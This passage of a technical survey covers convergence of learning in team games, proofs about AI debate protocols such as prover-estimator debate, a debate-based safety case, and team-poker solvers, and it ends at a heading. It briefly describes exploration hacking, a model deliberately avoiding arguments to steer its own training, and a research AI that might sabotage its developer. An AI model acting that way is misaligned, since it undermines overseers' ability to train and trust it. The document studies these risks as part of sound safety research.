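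The penalty gives the adversary a unique best reply that changes continuously with the team's strategies. Once the team has settled, this reply is close to an equilibrium strategy, so the linear program is unnecessary. In the unanimity game, if both members show heads with probability $1/2 + a$, the adversary shows heads with probability $1/2 + a/\nu$, or with the nearest valid probability if that value is outside $[0, 1]$. Without the penalty, its reply would jump from tails to heads as $a$ passed zero.

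The bound for learning from samples alone is about $1/\varepsilon^{16}$ games, so halving the error $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound by about 65,000. The team makes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^5$ updates. Before each one, the adversary trains for roughly $1/\varepsilon^5$ updates of its own, and each of those uses on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$ sampled games.

### Why the adversary has to respond fully

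The two sides also have to take turns, and a small calculation shows what can happen if they don't. Suppose all three players in the unanimity game take gradient steps at the same time. Let $s$ be the sum of the two members' deviations from one half, and $b$ the adversary's deviation. Then

$$s' = s - 2b, \qquad b' = s.$$

The eigenvalues are $(1 \pm i\sqrt{7})/2$. Their real part is positive, so the players spiral away from the equilibrium even though there is only one adversary. If the adversary learns $c$ times as fast, the second equation becomes $b' = cs$, but the real part is still $1/2$ for every $c$ above 1.

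With the quadratic penalty, the second equation becomes $b' = c(s - 2\nu b)$. For $\nu$ below 1, the equilibrium is stable when $c$ exceeds $1/(2\nu)$. At $\nu = 0.1$, the adversary must learn more than five times as fast as the members. In this game, a penalty and a faster adversary can replace the adversary's separate training runs. The 2024 paper by Kalogiannis and colleagues leaves open whether a scheme with two learning speeds works for all Markov games with a single adversary.

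### What goes wrong with two adversaries

With two adversaries, a team can still run gradient descent on its worst-case loss if the adversaries always find their best joint reply. But the linear program that recovers the adversaries' equilibrium strategies no longer works, because it may mix joint replies in a way that requires a shared coin flip. In generalized matching pennies, team A minimizes its worst-case loss when each member flips a fair coin. Team B's best joint replies are then for both members to play heads or both to play tails. The linear program would mix these two replies equally, which B's members can't do by flipping separate coins.

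In that game, team B happens to complete an equilibrium if its members flip separate fair coins. This is no longer true in the variant where $\omega = 1/2$ and the stake doubles whenever team A agrees on heads and team B also agrees. There, A's best guarantee requires each member to show heads with probability $\sqrt{2} - 1$, or 41.4%, while the equilibrium probability is 42.4%. Descending on the worst case therefore takes team A to a point that isn't part of any Nash equilibrium.

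In 2025, Anagnostides and colleagues reviewed efficient algorithms for finding Nash equilibria in team games, all of which assume that the team faces a single adversary. A later PPAD-completeness result makes an equally fast algorithm unlikely for games with two players on each team.

### One controller for the whole team

If one controller chooses every team member's actions, the team acts as a single player. When both teams work this way, the minimax theorem applies again, and so does the two-player guarantee that low regret brings average strategies close to equilibrium. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) and *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) both state this guarantee.

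Here a team's regret compares its results with the best joint action. Players who learn separately can each have no regret while their team still has some, as happens to both teams at the equilibrium of generalized matching pennies. Garrido-Merchán therefore accepts treating a team as a single player when a central planner chooses its actions, but not when its members learn independently, because this doesn't specify which of several optimal joint actions each member should aim for.

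A team of $n$ members with $k$ actions each has $k^n$ joint actions, so ten members with ten actions each have ten billion. The number of rounds needed for learning grows much more slowly. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and $N$ joint actions on each side, the standard regret bound for multiplicative weights gives an error of $\varepsilon$ after about $2\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. For ten billion joint actions and an error of 0.01, that is about 460,000 rounds, but each team has to update ten billion probabilities in every round. A neural network can avoid listing all the joint actions by choosing the members' actions one after another, with each choice depending on the previous ones, but the regret bound doesn't cover training such a network.

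To play the average strategy, the team members must all draw the same random training round and use the controller's strategy from it. The method therefore finds a correlated team-maxmin equilibrium and requires shared randomness both during and after training.

Hollender and colleagues point out that a polynomial-time algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium when a team with one controller faces several adversaries who don't affect one another and the payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on two players.

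### A reward for randomness

Another approach leaves the players independent and changes their rewards. An entropy bonus adds $\tau H(p)$ to the reward of a player who shows heads with probability $p$, where

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The bonus is largest for a fair coin. At $p = 1/2 + a$, for small $a$, it changes at a rate of about $-4\tau a$. In generalized matching pennies, the first member of team A therefore changes its probability at the rate

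$$b_1 + b_2 + 2\omega a_2 - 4\tau a_1.$$

The eigenvalues $2\omega \pm 2i$, which made both teams spiral outward, become $2\omega - 4\tau \pm 2i$, so the equilibrium is stable when $\tau$ exceeds $\omega/2$.

With small enough steps, players above this threshold also converge from distant starting points. Let $Q$ be the sum of the four squared deviations. The contest between the teams cancels out of its rate of change, the reward for agreement contributes at most $4\omega Q$, and the bonus contributes $-8\tau Q$ or less. So

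$$Q' \le (4\omega - 8\tau)\,Q,$$

and $Q$ shrinks to zero if $\tau > \omega/2$. Below the threshold, the players spiral outward until the bonus holds them back, since its pull grows without limit near probabilities of 0 and 1. They then keep circling.

For $\omega = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.25. With $\tau = 0.3$, gradient steps must still be smaller than about 0.1 for learning to converge near the equilibrium.

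The bonus doesn't change the equilibrium of generalized matching pennies, which is already as random as possible, but it can change the equilibrium of other games. In the variant with the doubled stake, a bonus with $\tau = 0.3$ moves the probability of heads from 42.4% to 41.5% for A's members and from 52.7% to 49.4% for B's. The bonus can also make players choose worse options. If one option's payoff is 1 higher than the other's, a player with this bonus still takes the worse one 3.4% of the time.

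At the new resting point, a player with $m$ actions can gain at most $\tau \ln m$ by switching alone if the entropy bonus is not counted, because entropy always lies between 0 and $\ln m$. For a player choosing heads or tails with $\tau = 0.3$, this is about 0.21. A debater can choose from so many possible texts that the bound is too large to be useful.

A trainer could try to remove the distortion by gradually lowering $\tau$, but in generalized matching pennies the players would start to spiral outward again once $\tau$ fell below $\omega/2$. In Kalogiannis and colleagues' single-adversary algorithm, the adversary finishes responding before the team moves, so the penalty can be made proportional to the allowed error without causing this problem.

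### Penalties for leaving a reference model

Reinforcement learning on language models often includes a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model. If the reference shows heads with probability $r$, the divergence is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r}.$$

When $r = 1/2$, the KL divergence of $p$ from $r$ equals $\ln 2 - H(p)$, so a KL penalty of strength $\tau$ has the same effect as the entropy bonus. Other values of $r$ damp the motion equally at any given $p$, but they pull the players towards a different point.

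Suppose all four players in generalized matching pennies have a reference strategy that shows heads 90% of the time, with $\omega = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.3$. Learning then has a stable resting point where team A's members show heads about 86% of the time and team B's about 27%. An opposing team that always showed two tails would win about 0.85 per round against these A players, whereas A players who flipped fair coins would lose at most 0.25. A KL penalty can therefore make training settle on strategies that are easy to exploit.

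The trainer can avoid this by letting the reference slowly follow the trained model. If the reference deviates from one half by $\theta$, then near the equilibrium the penalty contributes about $-4\tau(a - \theta)$ to a player's rate of change. This is the same feedback that Kalogiannis and colleagues use in KPV-GDA, with $k = -4\tau$. Their stability condition for generalized matching pennies becomes

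$$\frac{\omega}{2} < \tau < \frac{\omega}{2} + \frac{1}{2\omega},$$

or between 0.25 and 1.25 for $\omega = 0.5$. At rest, the reference coincides with the players' strategies, so the penalty no longer distorts the equilibrium. The guarantee has the same limits as KPV-GDA's, and a suitable $\tau$ depends on the game.

### Adding best responses to a population

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a method that keeps every strategy it has trained. In the team version, each side has a list of complete team plans. The method plays every plan on one list against every plan on the other and records the results in a payoff table. It solves this table as a two-player zero-sum game, which gives each side a mixture of plans. Each team then trains a best response to the other side's mixture and adds it to its own list. The process repeats until neither team can find an improvement.

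If both lists in generalized matching pennies contain only "two heads", Team B's best response is two tails. Once B has switched, A's best response is also two tails. The table is now ordinary matching pennies, whose solution has each team mix the two plans equally. No joint action earns either team more than 0 against that mixture, so the method stops at the equilibrium with shared randomness. The members of each team must draw their plan together, as with the average from a joint controller.

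With finitely many pure plans and exact best responses, the method always finishes, because every round before the last adds a new plan. But it may have to add all of them. Suppose team A wins only if its joint action matches team B's exactly. If A never used some joint action, B could always choose that one and never lose. B must also use all of its joint actions, and equally often. So both lists must grow to include all $k^n$ plans.

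Best responses must be exact because the method stops when its search finds no better plan, even if one exists. If it trained only one team member at a time, it could miss plans that require members to change together. In the unanimity game, if all three players started with heads, it would stop with the team at 0. A joint search would find that two tails score 1 against heads, and the method would then reach the team's best guarantee of 1/2.

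A search that always comes within $\delta$ of the best response would be good enough. If it finds no improvement for either team, the two teams' possible gains add up to at most $2\delta$. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee coming within $\delta$ of the best response. Freezing the opponents gives teammates a fixed common objective, which removes the cause of the spiralling, but they can still settle on an option worth 1 when another is worth 3. When teammates hold private information, finding their best joint plan is NP-hard even against frozen opponents.

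For a debating team, this means training all the members together against a frozen mixture of earlier opponents. If that training produces no improvement, the team may be at equilibrium, or its members may have missed a change that works only when they make it together.

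## What proofs about debate assume about training

Debate theory mostly concerns debaters who have already reached an equilibrium. Its theorems describe what a judge can learn from such debaters and rely on training to produce them. How much training must achieve depends on the protocol, meaning the debate's rules and rewards.

### What optimal play makes possible

Irving and colleagues measured the power of debate by the problems a judge could settle with its help. Let the judge be an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Alone, it can decide only the problems in P, which are those that such algorithms can solve. If a debater may hand it evidence $x$ about a question $q$, it can also decide problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. If a second debater may answer with $y$, the first can win exactly when

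$$\exists x\, \forall y:\ H(q,x,y) = 1,$$

where $H$ is the judge's verdict. Every further statement adds another "there exists" or "for all". With polynomially many statements, optimal play lets the judge decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

In one example, the debaters count the primes below a huge number, say $2^{300}$. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After 300 rounds only one number remains, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

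The theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and choose the best statement every time. If Bob picks the false half 99% of the time, he follows Alice's lie to the end in only $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, of debates. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that real systems can reach only approximately optimal play. They hoped that debaters near the optimum would still try to be honest, but called this "far from a solid argument".

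### Lies that neither debater can locate

Realistic debaters have limited computing power, which can make dishonesty a winning strategy. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Both she and her opponent, Bob, can use a fast test to learn that the claim is false. Alice then divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of the intervals contains a factor. To refute her, Bob must name an interval that does, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one. An argument with a flaw that both debaters know exists but neither can find is called an obfuscated argument.

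*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids the problem by requiring that the debater with the correct answer can win within a fixed time limit. Honesty is then the better strategy even for debaters with limited computing power. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form humans could check, and the result doesn't establish that gradient steps would find the winning strategy.

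### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Bob express doubt without locating the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. They proceed as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small bonus if a random draw from Bob's probability agrees with her answer.
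2. Alice states whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also divides the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims. Alice gains if these imply a different probability for the main claim, in the direction she named, and loses if they differ in the other direction.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the debate continues with that one in the same way.
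5. At the end, a human judges the last subclaim. Alice gains if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she named.

Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's. The possible reward grows by a factor $\rho$ each round, where $\rho$ measures how sensitive a conclusion is to errors in its subclaims. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$.

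Suppose six of nine studies support a drug, and the claim is that most do. Two of the six would have to be flawed to overturn the majority. Bob could guarantee that the majority fails by always doubting two of the six, chosen at random, which would give each a one-third chance of being flawed. The argument is therefore 3-stable ($\rho = 3$). If only five studies supported the drug, $\rho$ would be 5. For a proof with a hundred steps, all of which must hold, $\rho$ is 100.

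With one level of subclaims and $\rho = 3$, an honest Alice earns 1/9 against an honest Bob. If Bob dishonestly starts at 40%, her expected bonus falls to about 0.04. If he then gives accurate probabilities for the nine studies, they contradict his 40% and he loses 0.2. He could avoid the contradiction by giving each of the six supporting studies a probability of 80%, with his doubts falling on two studies at a time. But then Alice picks one of the six, the judge confirms it, and Bob loses 0.2 anyway. Either way Alice ends up with about 0.24, so Bob would have done better to be honest.

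A dishonest Alice has the opposite problem. If one of her $q$ subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a $1/q$ chance of being false. Whichever subclaim she picks, she can't expect to show that his estimate is far off, so she gains little.

### The equilibrium theorem and its demands

An honest Alice needs two things to win. She must know the correct answer to every subclaim that could come up, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call provability, and her argument must be stable. Neither condition is needed to stop a dishonest Alice. If Alice knows only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol may reject it, so instability costs usefulness rather than safety. (An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected.)

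The theorem concerns Stackelberg equilibria, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob gives his best reply. If Alice is wrong on a fraction $\gamma$ of questions and there are $d$ levels of subclaims, Bob can limit her average payoff to about $(1-\gamma)/\rho^{d+1}$. She would get about $1/\rho^{d+1}$ by being honest, so she would gain by switching unless $\gamma$ is small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that at every sufficiently accurate equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction $1 - 5\varepsilon$ of questions correctly.

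"Sufficiently accurate" means that neither player can gain as much as $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$. For $\rho = 4$, five levels and a guarantee of 95% accuracy, this bound is about 2.4 millionths, while the judge's final verdict alone can be worth up to 1. The theorem also requires that provability and stability each fail on at most about 2.4 questions per million.

It also isn't clear how training would find Bob's strategy. The proof starts with uniform probabilities and corrects them wherever Alice could distinguish them from the truth. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof counts the corrections only to show that a reasonably small Bob exists. Even so, Bob's size grows with $q2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per step. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 1.2 billion for nine.

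For practical training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she learns against something close to his best reply. The algorithms that converge for a team facing one adversary use the same idea.

They also suggest judging whether training has succeeded by Alice's average payoff. If she has stable arguments that she understands, she gets about $1/\rho^{d+1}$ by being honest. A lower payoff therefore means either that training has failed or that she has no such arguments. If she gets that payoff against a Bob who replies well, she must be right on nearly all questions.

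A high payoff for Alice is not enough, because Bob may be playing badly. In the example of the nine studies, Alice earned more than twice the honest amount because Bob made a mistake. A dishonest Alice could also do well against a Bob who hasn't yet learned to doubt her. To rule this out, a developer could freeze Alice, keep training Bob and see whether her payoff falls. This works only if Bob's training is good enough to find the replies that would hurt her.

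### Making honesty the best reply to everything

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim to pursue.

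If Alice falsely claims a majority by listing six of nine studies as supportive, at least two of those six claims are false. Bob can pick one at random and catch a false claim with probability at least 1/3. Over five such levels, his chance of picking a false claim every time is at least 1/243. About 730 debates give him a 95% chance of exposing Alice, while a full search would mean checking 59,049 final claims. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats the judge as a black box can do fundamentally better.

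Here Bob's strategy doesn't depend on Alice's, and the guarantee holds for each individual question instead of on average. Li and colleagues argue that such an equilibrium is also much easier to train for. It gives each debater a fixed target, which should reduce the cycling seen in matching pennies. But if Alice is always honest, Bob loses whatever he does, so training no longer reinforces looking for lies. He could forget how to find them, the same failure that Irving and colleagues feared in 2018.

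### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The system works in an offline datacentre. Their argument has four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
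2. At such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during deployment because debate training continues.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

To support the claim about equilibrium, Buhl and colleagues would first prove that debaters of realistic size can be at equilibrium. They would then show that training has settled by observing that more training brings little improvement and that the outputs look reasonable. Finally, they would argue that the result is close to a global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain even from a large change of strategy.

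Two debaters can keep changing while the score between them stays level, so a level score doesn't show that training has settled. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety argument based on debate, but they don't think a strong argument of this kind is possible with current techniques. Their argument can fail if training never reaches an equilibrium, if it reaches only a local one, or if the judge is wrong.

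### When training misses the equilibrium

Buhl and colleagues offer what they call weak evidence that training can find an equilibrium efficiently. If all strategies and payoffs fit in a table, an algorithm can compute the equilibrium in polynomial time. They note that debate doesn't fit in such a table. Even for games that do, this evidence doesn't apply to a team without shared randomness, because the team's best commitment is NP-hard to find.

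Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, try to avoid the table. They assume that each debater can call on an oracle, a procedure that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. Always playing that reply is fictitious play, which is too predictable. Chen and colleagues therefore use an oracle that adds a random bonus to each possible statement before choosing the best. Over $T$ rounds with $N$ possible statements, the player's regret is then on the order of

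$$\sqrt{T \ln N}.$$

The logarithm greatly reduces the number of rounds needed. For statements of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, $\ln N$ is about 1,080. Ignoring constant factors, regret per round falls to 0.05 after about 430,000 rounds, which brings the average strategies of two such debaters close to equilibrium.

However, this analysis counts each oracle call as a single step, even though finding the best reply is most of the work of training a language model. The guarantee also covers only average play. A team would need shared randomness and an oracle for joint replies.

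Chen and colleagues also ran a small experiment on 100 reading-comprehension questions, with GPT-3.5 as both the debaters and the judge. They imitated the noisy oracle by having the debaters sample their words at random and by adding noise to the judge's probabilities shown to the debaters. With both changes, the judge chose the correct answer more often than without noise ($p = 0.045$, one-tailed). However, they tested three noisy variants, and this result would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. They did not update the models' weights, so the experiment is not evidence that training converges.

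The oracle approach takes the payoffs as given. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who must discover how the judge decides. They see only the verdicts, not the true answers. In one example, they repeatedly face the same yes-or-no question. The proposer gives an answer with either a sound or an unsound argument. The sound argument leads the judge to the truth whatever the responder says, while the unsound one leads the judge to accept whichever answer the responder gives.

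Suppose each debater minimizes its worst-case losses. The responder's worst case is a proposer that always uses the sound argument, because the responder then loses every round whatever it does. By this standard, all the responder's strategies are equally good, including always agreeing with the proposer. With probability 1/4, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the unsound argument. If the responder always agrees, the proposer wins every round and never changes. The win rate is then stable, even though every answer is wrong and the responder could win any round by disagreeing.

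Lechner and colleagues fix this by not penalizing the responder for rounds in which it faced an irrefutable argument. They prove that the number of wrong answers is then at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets. In the example, the expected number of mistakes drops to at most 1.5, however long the debates go on. But in practice, a trainer often wouldn't know which arguments were irrefutable.

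In another example, even with this change, opposed debaters can meet their worst-case targets and still be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues therefore suggest exploring cooperative training. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected the idea, because a trainer who can't recognize honesty might reward them for agreeing on the same lie.

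### When training reaches only a local equilibrium

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agreeable responder stays stuck only if it never tries disagreeing. If it tried, it would win, and training would reinforce the change. A model might also deliberately avoid certain arguments to keep training from reinforcing them, which is called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues guess that exploration hacking is the main reason training might settle at the wrong equilibrium. They admit that this is mostly a hunch, and they have no good evidence that gradient descent won't get stuck for more ordinary reasons.

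Their safety case therefore needs evidence that the debaters haven't missed strategies with much higher rewards. They don't yet know how to get that evidence. One idea is to draw many answers from a trusted model, keep the best, and compare its reward with the trained debater's. Another is to train Bob further against a frozen Alice, as in the test of her payoff above.

The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also considers it an open problem whether training that has converged has reached an equilibrium. It notes that learning theory guarantees near-optimal results only for convex problems, in which every local optimum is also a global one. Training a neural network is not a convex problem. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* also raises the question of whether debate would have different equilibria under other models of limited reasoning.

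For a team, evidence about exploration would also have to cover changes that members make together, because a team can stay stuck even after each member has tried every alternative alone.

### When the equilibrium is right for the wrong judge

The MNIST experiment by Irving and colleagues shows how much a judge can matter even when the debaters aren't trained. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels that they revealed. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Instead of learning a strategy, they chose each pixel by simulating 10,000 continuations of the game, with full access to the judge. Debate raised accuracy from 59.4% with randomly chosen pixels to 88.9%, but the dishonest debater still won on about 11% of the images.

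Most of the successful lies were about 8s and 9s. The debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest debater couldn't point to a dark spot where an 8 would have been bright. More search would probably not have helped much, because the rules kept the decisive evidence from the judge.

In the safety case, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an impossibly long process in which judges examine every branch of every argument. The debaters' answers at equilibrium should match the result of this process, but that result may be wrong. The judges' random errors should average out over training, but any biases they share won't. Alice might also use a word in different senses in different subclaims. A judge who sees only the final subclaim would miss this, though a protocol with cross-examination could expose it.

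A few wrong verdicts can also cause disproportionately many mistakes during learning. Lechner and colleagues define $d$ as the most mistakes that the best deterministic cooperating debaters can be forced to make when the judge is always right. If the judge may be wrong in $k$ rounds, the number of mistakes on some problems grows in proportion to $kd$. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers apart from $k$ errors, the number of mistakes can stay close to $k$ when $k$ is large. Debaters can do worse because they never see the true answers, so they can't easily tell when a verdict is wrong.

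*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even honest debaters with a reliable judge can reveal information in the transcript that they should have kept private. Preventing this would require rewarding more than correct answers, which would change the game and its equilibria.

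## Experiments in poker and bridge

In a small card game, a computer can calculate the best possible reply to a player's strategy, which nobody can do for a trained debater. Researchers can therefore calculate exactly how much a team could guarantee itself and how far a learned strategy falls short of that. They usually test on three-player poker in which two players secretly collude against the third and share their winnings and losses.

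In three-player Kuhn poker, each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card. Players can check or bet one chip, and once somebody bets, the others must call or fold. The highest card among the remaining players wins. Leduc poker adds a second round of betting, several cards of each rank, and a shared card that players can pair with their own. The colluders can agree on anything before the deal, but they can't show each other their cards.

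### Private cards and forgetting

To play both colluding hands without breaking this rule, one person would have to look at the first hand, choose an action, and forget the hand before looking at the second. A team therefore resembles a single player with imperfect recall. Standard poker solvers randomize separately at each decision. By Kuhn's theorem, a player who forgets nothing can do as well this way as by randomly drawing a complete plan before the game. A team whose members randomize separately generally can't do as well as one that draws a joint plan.

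Farina, Celli and colleagues pointed out in *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games* (2018) that teammates who plan together before a game can pass information through public actions. They can hide that information from the opponent by secretly choosing their code at random. Suppose they toss a coin before the deal to decide whether a check by the first teammate means a king or a jack. The partner then knows which card it is, while an opponent who knows the scheme but not the result of the toss knows only that it is one of the two.

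The difficulty is the number of possible plans. With three cards in the deck, each player can face 12 situations with two actions each, so the two colluders have $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, joint plans. With twelve cards they have $2^{96}$. Many of these plans differ only in situations that never arise, but even counting those as the same plan, the number still grows exponentially with the number of cards.

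### Building a list of plans

*Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) gave exact algorithms for teams that can talk throughout the game, only beforehand, or not at all. It also showed that the loss from limited communication can grow without bound as games get larger. The algorithm for teams that can talk only beforehand uses column generation. Like policy-space response oracles (PSRO), it adds a new best joint plan to the team's list in each round, but it doesn't limit the opponent to a list. A linear program finds the team's best mixture of its listed plans and the opponent's best defence against them, and the algorithm stops when no new plan improves on the mixture.

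The final mixture is a correlated team-maxmin equilibrium (TMECor), which gives the team its best guaranteed payoff when teammates share a random draw that the opponent can't see. In three-card Kuhn poker, some optimal mixture uses at most 25 of the 17 million plans. The slow step is searching for each new plan, which is NP-hard.

Fictitious team play, introduced by Farina and colleagues in 2018, rewrites the game so that the team first picks a complete plan for one member and hides it from the opponent. That member follows the plan, and only the second member, who knows it, still makes decisions, so the team no longer forgets anything. The team and the opponent then use ordinary fictitious play. With exact best replies, their average strategies converge to a TMECor.

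In seven-card Kuhn poker, column generation took 2 hours and 50 minutes. Fictitious team play came within 1% of equilibrium in six and a half minutes and within 0.5% in 24 minutes. In Leduc poker with three ranks, column generation ran out of memory, while fictitious team play came within 1% of equilibrium after about an hour and a half but didn't get within 0.5% in a day.

These percentages make the errors look smaller than they are. Each is a share of the range between the team's best and worst results, which is 6 chips in Kuhn and 21 in this version of Leduc. An error of 1% in Kuhn is therefore 0.06 chips, about twice what the colluders won per hand in the seven-card game.

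The results also show that self-play scores can overstate a strategy's strength. After 1,000 rounds of fictitious team play in three-rank Leduc, with the opponent acting last, the team's average strategy won 0.15 chips per hand against the opponent's average strategy but lost 0.04 against an opponent that replied optimally.

Farina and colleagues also compared teams with and without a shared draw. For four-card Kuhn with the opponent acting second, an optimizer found independent strategies that guarantee the team 0.0237 chips per hand, though it couldn't prove they were the best. The paper lists 0.0335 for a team with a shared draw, but this can't be a guarantee, because a later exact calculation puts the highest possible guarantee at 0.0265. The shared draw therefore raises the guarantee by at most 0.0028 chips per hand, or about 12%. In the unanimity game with two teammates, a shared draw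 doubles the guarantee.

### How much shared randomness a team needs

That exact calculation comes from Farina, Celli and colleagues (2020), in *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies*. Each of their plans fixes all of one team member's actions but lets the other member randomize. Two or three such plans often guarantee nearly as much as the optimum with any number of plans. In twelve-card Kuhn with the opponent acting first, the best single plan guarantees 0.047 chips per hand and the best pair 0.0655, while the optimum is 0.0664. In a version of Leduc with two ranks and up to two raises, one plan guarantees 0.24 chips, two guarantee 0.70 and three guarantee 0.80, while the optimum is 0.84.

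A team may need only enough shared randomness to choose among a few plans, but it still has to find the right ones. Farina and colleagues tested how well self-play finds them. All three players independently ran a version of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which adjusts the strategy at each decision according to how much better the other actions would have done. Both colluders received the team's total payoff, much as a developer might train two models on a shared reward. In each round, the researchers sampled one plan for each colluder and added the pair to a list.

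In three-rank Leduc with the opponent acting last, the best mixture of the plans from 1,000 rounds guaranteed the team 0.087 chips per hand. With 10,000 rounds, this rose to 0.125, while the optimum was 0.293. With four ranks, 10,000 rounds gave 0.036 chips, while the optimum was 0.085. The results fell short because the sample lacked some of the plans that the team needed. A lack of shared randomness doesn't explain the shortfalls, because a linear program computed the best joint mixture of the sampled plans.

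Starting from the plans of the first 1,000 rounds, column generation found the missing plans and reached the three-rank optimum in 5 minutes and 20 seconds. Fictitious team play didn't get within 50% of the optimal value in six hours.

### The team belief DAG

Another approach is to imagine a coordinator who knows only what both teammates know. Before a colluder acts, the coordinator gives an instruction for every card the colluder might hold, such as "check with a king or a queen, otherwise bet". The colluder then follows the instruction for the card actually held. If the colluder checks, the coordinator and the partner can rule out every card except a king or a queen. Since the coordinator never sees a private card, it never has to forget one, and the solvers for ordinary two-player poker work again.

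The coordinator's belief is the set of deals it still considers possible. Zhang, Farina and Sandholm (2022) noticed in *Team Belief DAG* that different sequences of play can lead to the same belief. Their method stores each belief once and connects the beliefs in a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a network of arrows that never loop back. Carminati and colleagues count 618 million positions in eight-card Kuhn poker if the coordinator's game is written out as a tree, while the colluders' graph has 15.6 million arrows.

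The size of the graph depends mainly on how much teammates don't know about each other. Let $k$ be the largest number of private situations, counted over all team members, that are consistent with what the team knows in common. In Kuhn poker with $r$ cards, each colluder can hold any of them, so $k = 2r$. For a game with $H$ positions and at most $b$ actions at each, the size of the graph is at most of order

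$$H(b+1)^{k+1}.$$

In the experiments, two colluders face an opponent who acts last. The Leduc decks have three cards of each rank.

| Game | Positions | $k$ | Team's value (chips per hand) | Time with belief DAG | Time with column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 8 cards | 8,401 | 16 | −0.019 | 4.7 s | 0.2 s |
| Kuhn, 12 cards | 33,001 | 24 | −0.014 | Out of memory | 0.8 s |
| Leduc, 3 ranks, 1 bet per round | 12,688 | 6 | 0.215 | 0.02 s | 25 s |
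| Leduc, 5 ranks, 1 bet per round | 98,606 | 10 | 0.024 | 1.2 s | 7 min 23 s |
| Leduc, 2 ranks, up to 5 bets per round | 1,299,005 | 4 | 0.953 | 11 s | More than 6 hours |

The times are for reaching an exploitability of 0.1% of the payoff range and exclude setup, which took about a minute for the graph of eight-card Kuhn. The belief DAG handles the largest game in the table easily because its deck has only two ranks, but it fails on twelve-card Kuhn, which has far fewer positions. Column generation, by contrast, handles many possible private cards well but slows down when the betting is long.

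The belief DAG also works when both sides are teams. In a four-player version of three-rank Leduc with two pairs of colluders, the computation took 0.2 seconds and showed that the first pair can guarantee 0.147 chips per hand. This doesn't conflict with the hardness of finding Nash equilibria between teams, because the game is small and each pair shares a random draw that the other pair can't see.

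When two teams meet in a game with private information, a shared draw probably makes a team's guarantee easier to compute. Zhang and colleagues prove that an algorithm with access to a fast solver for NP problems could compute the guarantee efficiently with a shared draw, though it probably could not without one. Against a single opponent, the problem is NP-complete with or without a shared draw.

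All of these solvers have the complete game tree and plan for the whole team at once. Their success doesn't show that separate learners would find the same strategies, and the sampled plans in Leduc suggest that separate learners often wouldn't. The solvers also can't handle full-sized poker. In Texas hold'em, each player has one of 1,326 possible two-card hands, so Carminati and colleagues bound $k$ at 2,652 for a game between two pairs. Just two actions per decision would then give $3^{2652}$, a number with more than 1,200 digits.

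Neural networks don't need to list every belief. *Coordination in Adversarial Sequential Team Games via Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Celli, Ciccone and colleagues, 2019) applied them to teams that coordinate before play. However, when a game is too large to compute exact best replies, researchers can test such a network only by training an opponent against it, which gives just a lower bound on its exploitability.

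### Pluribus and the cost of collusion

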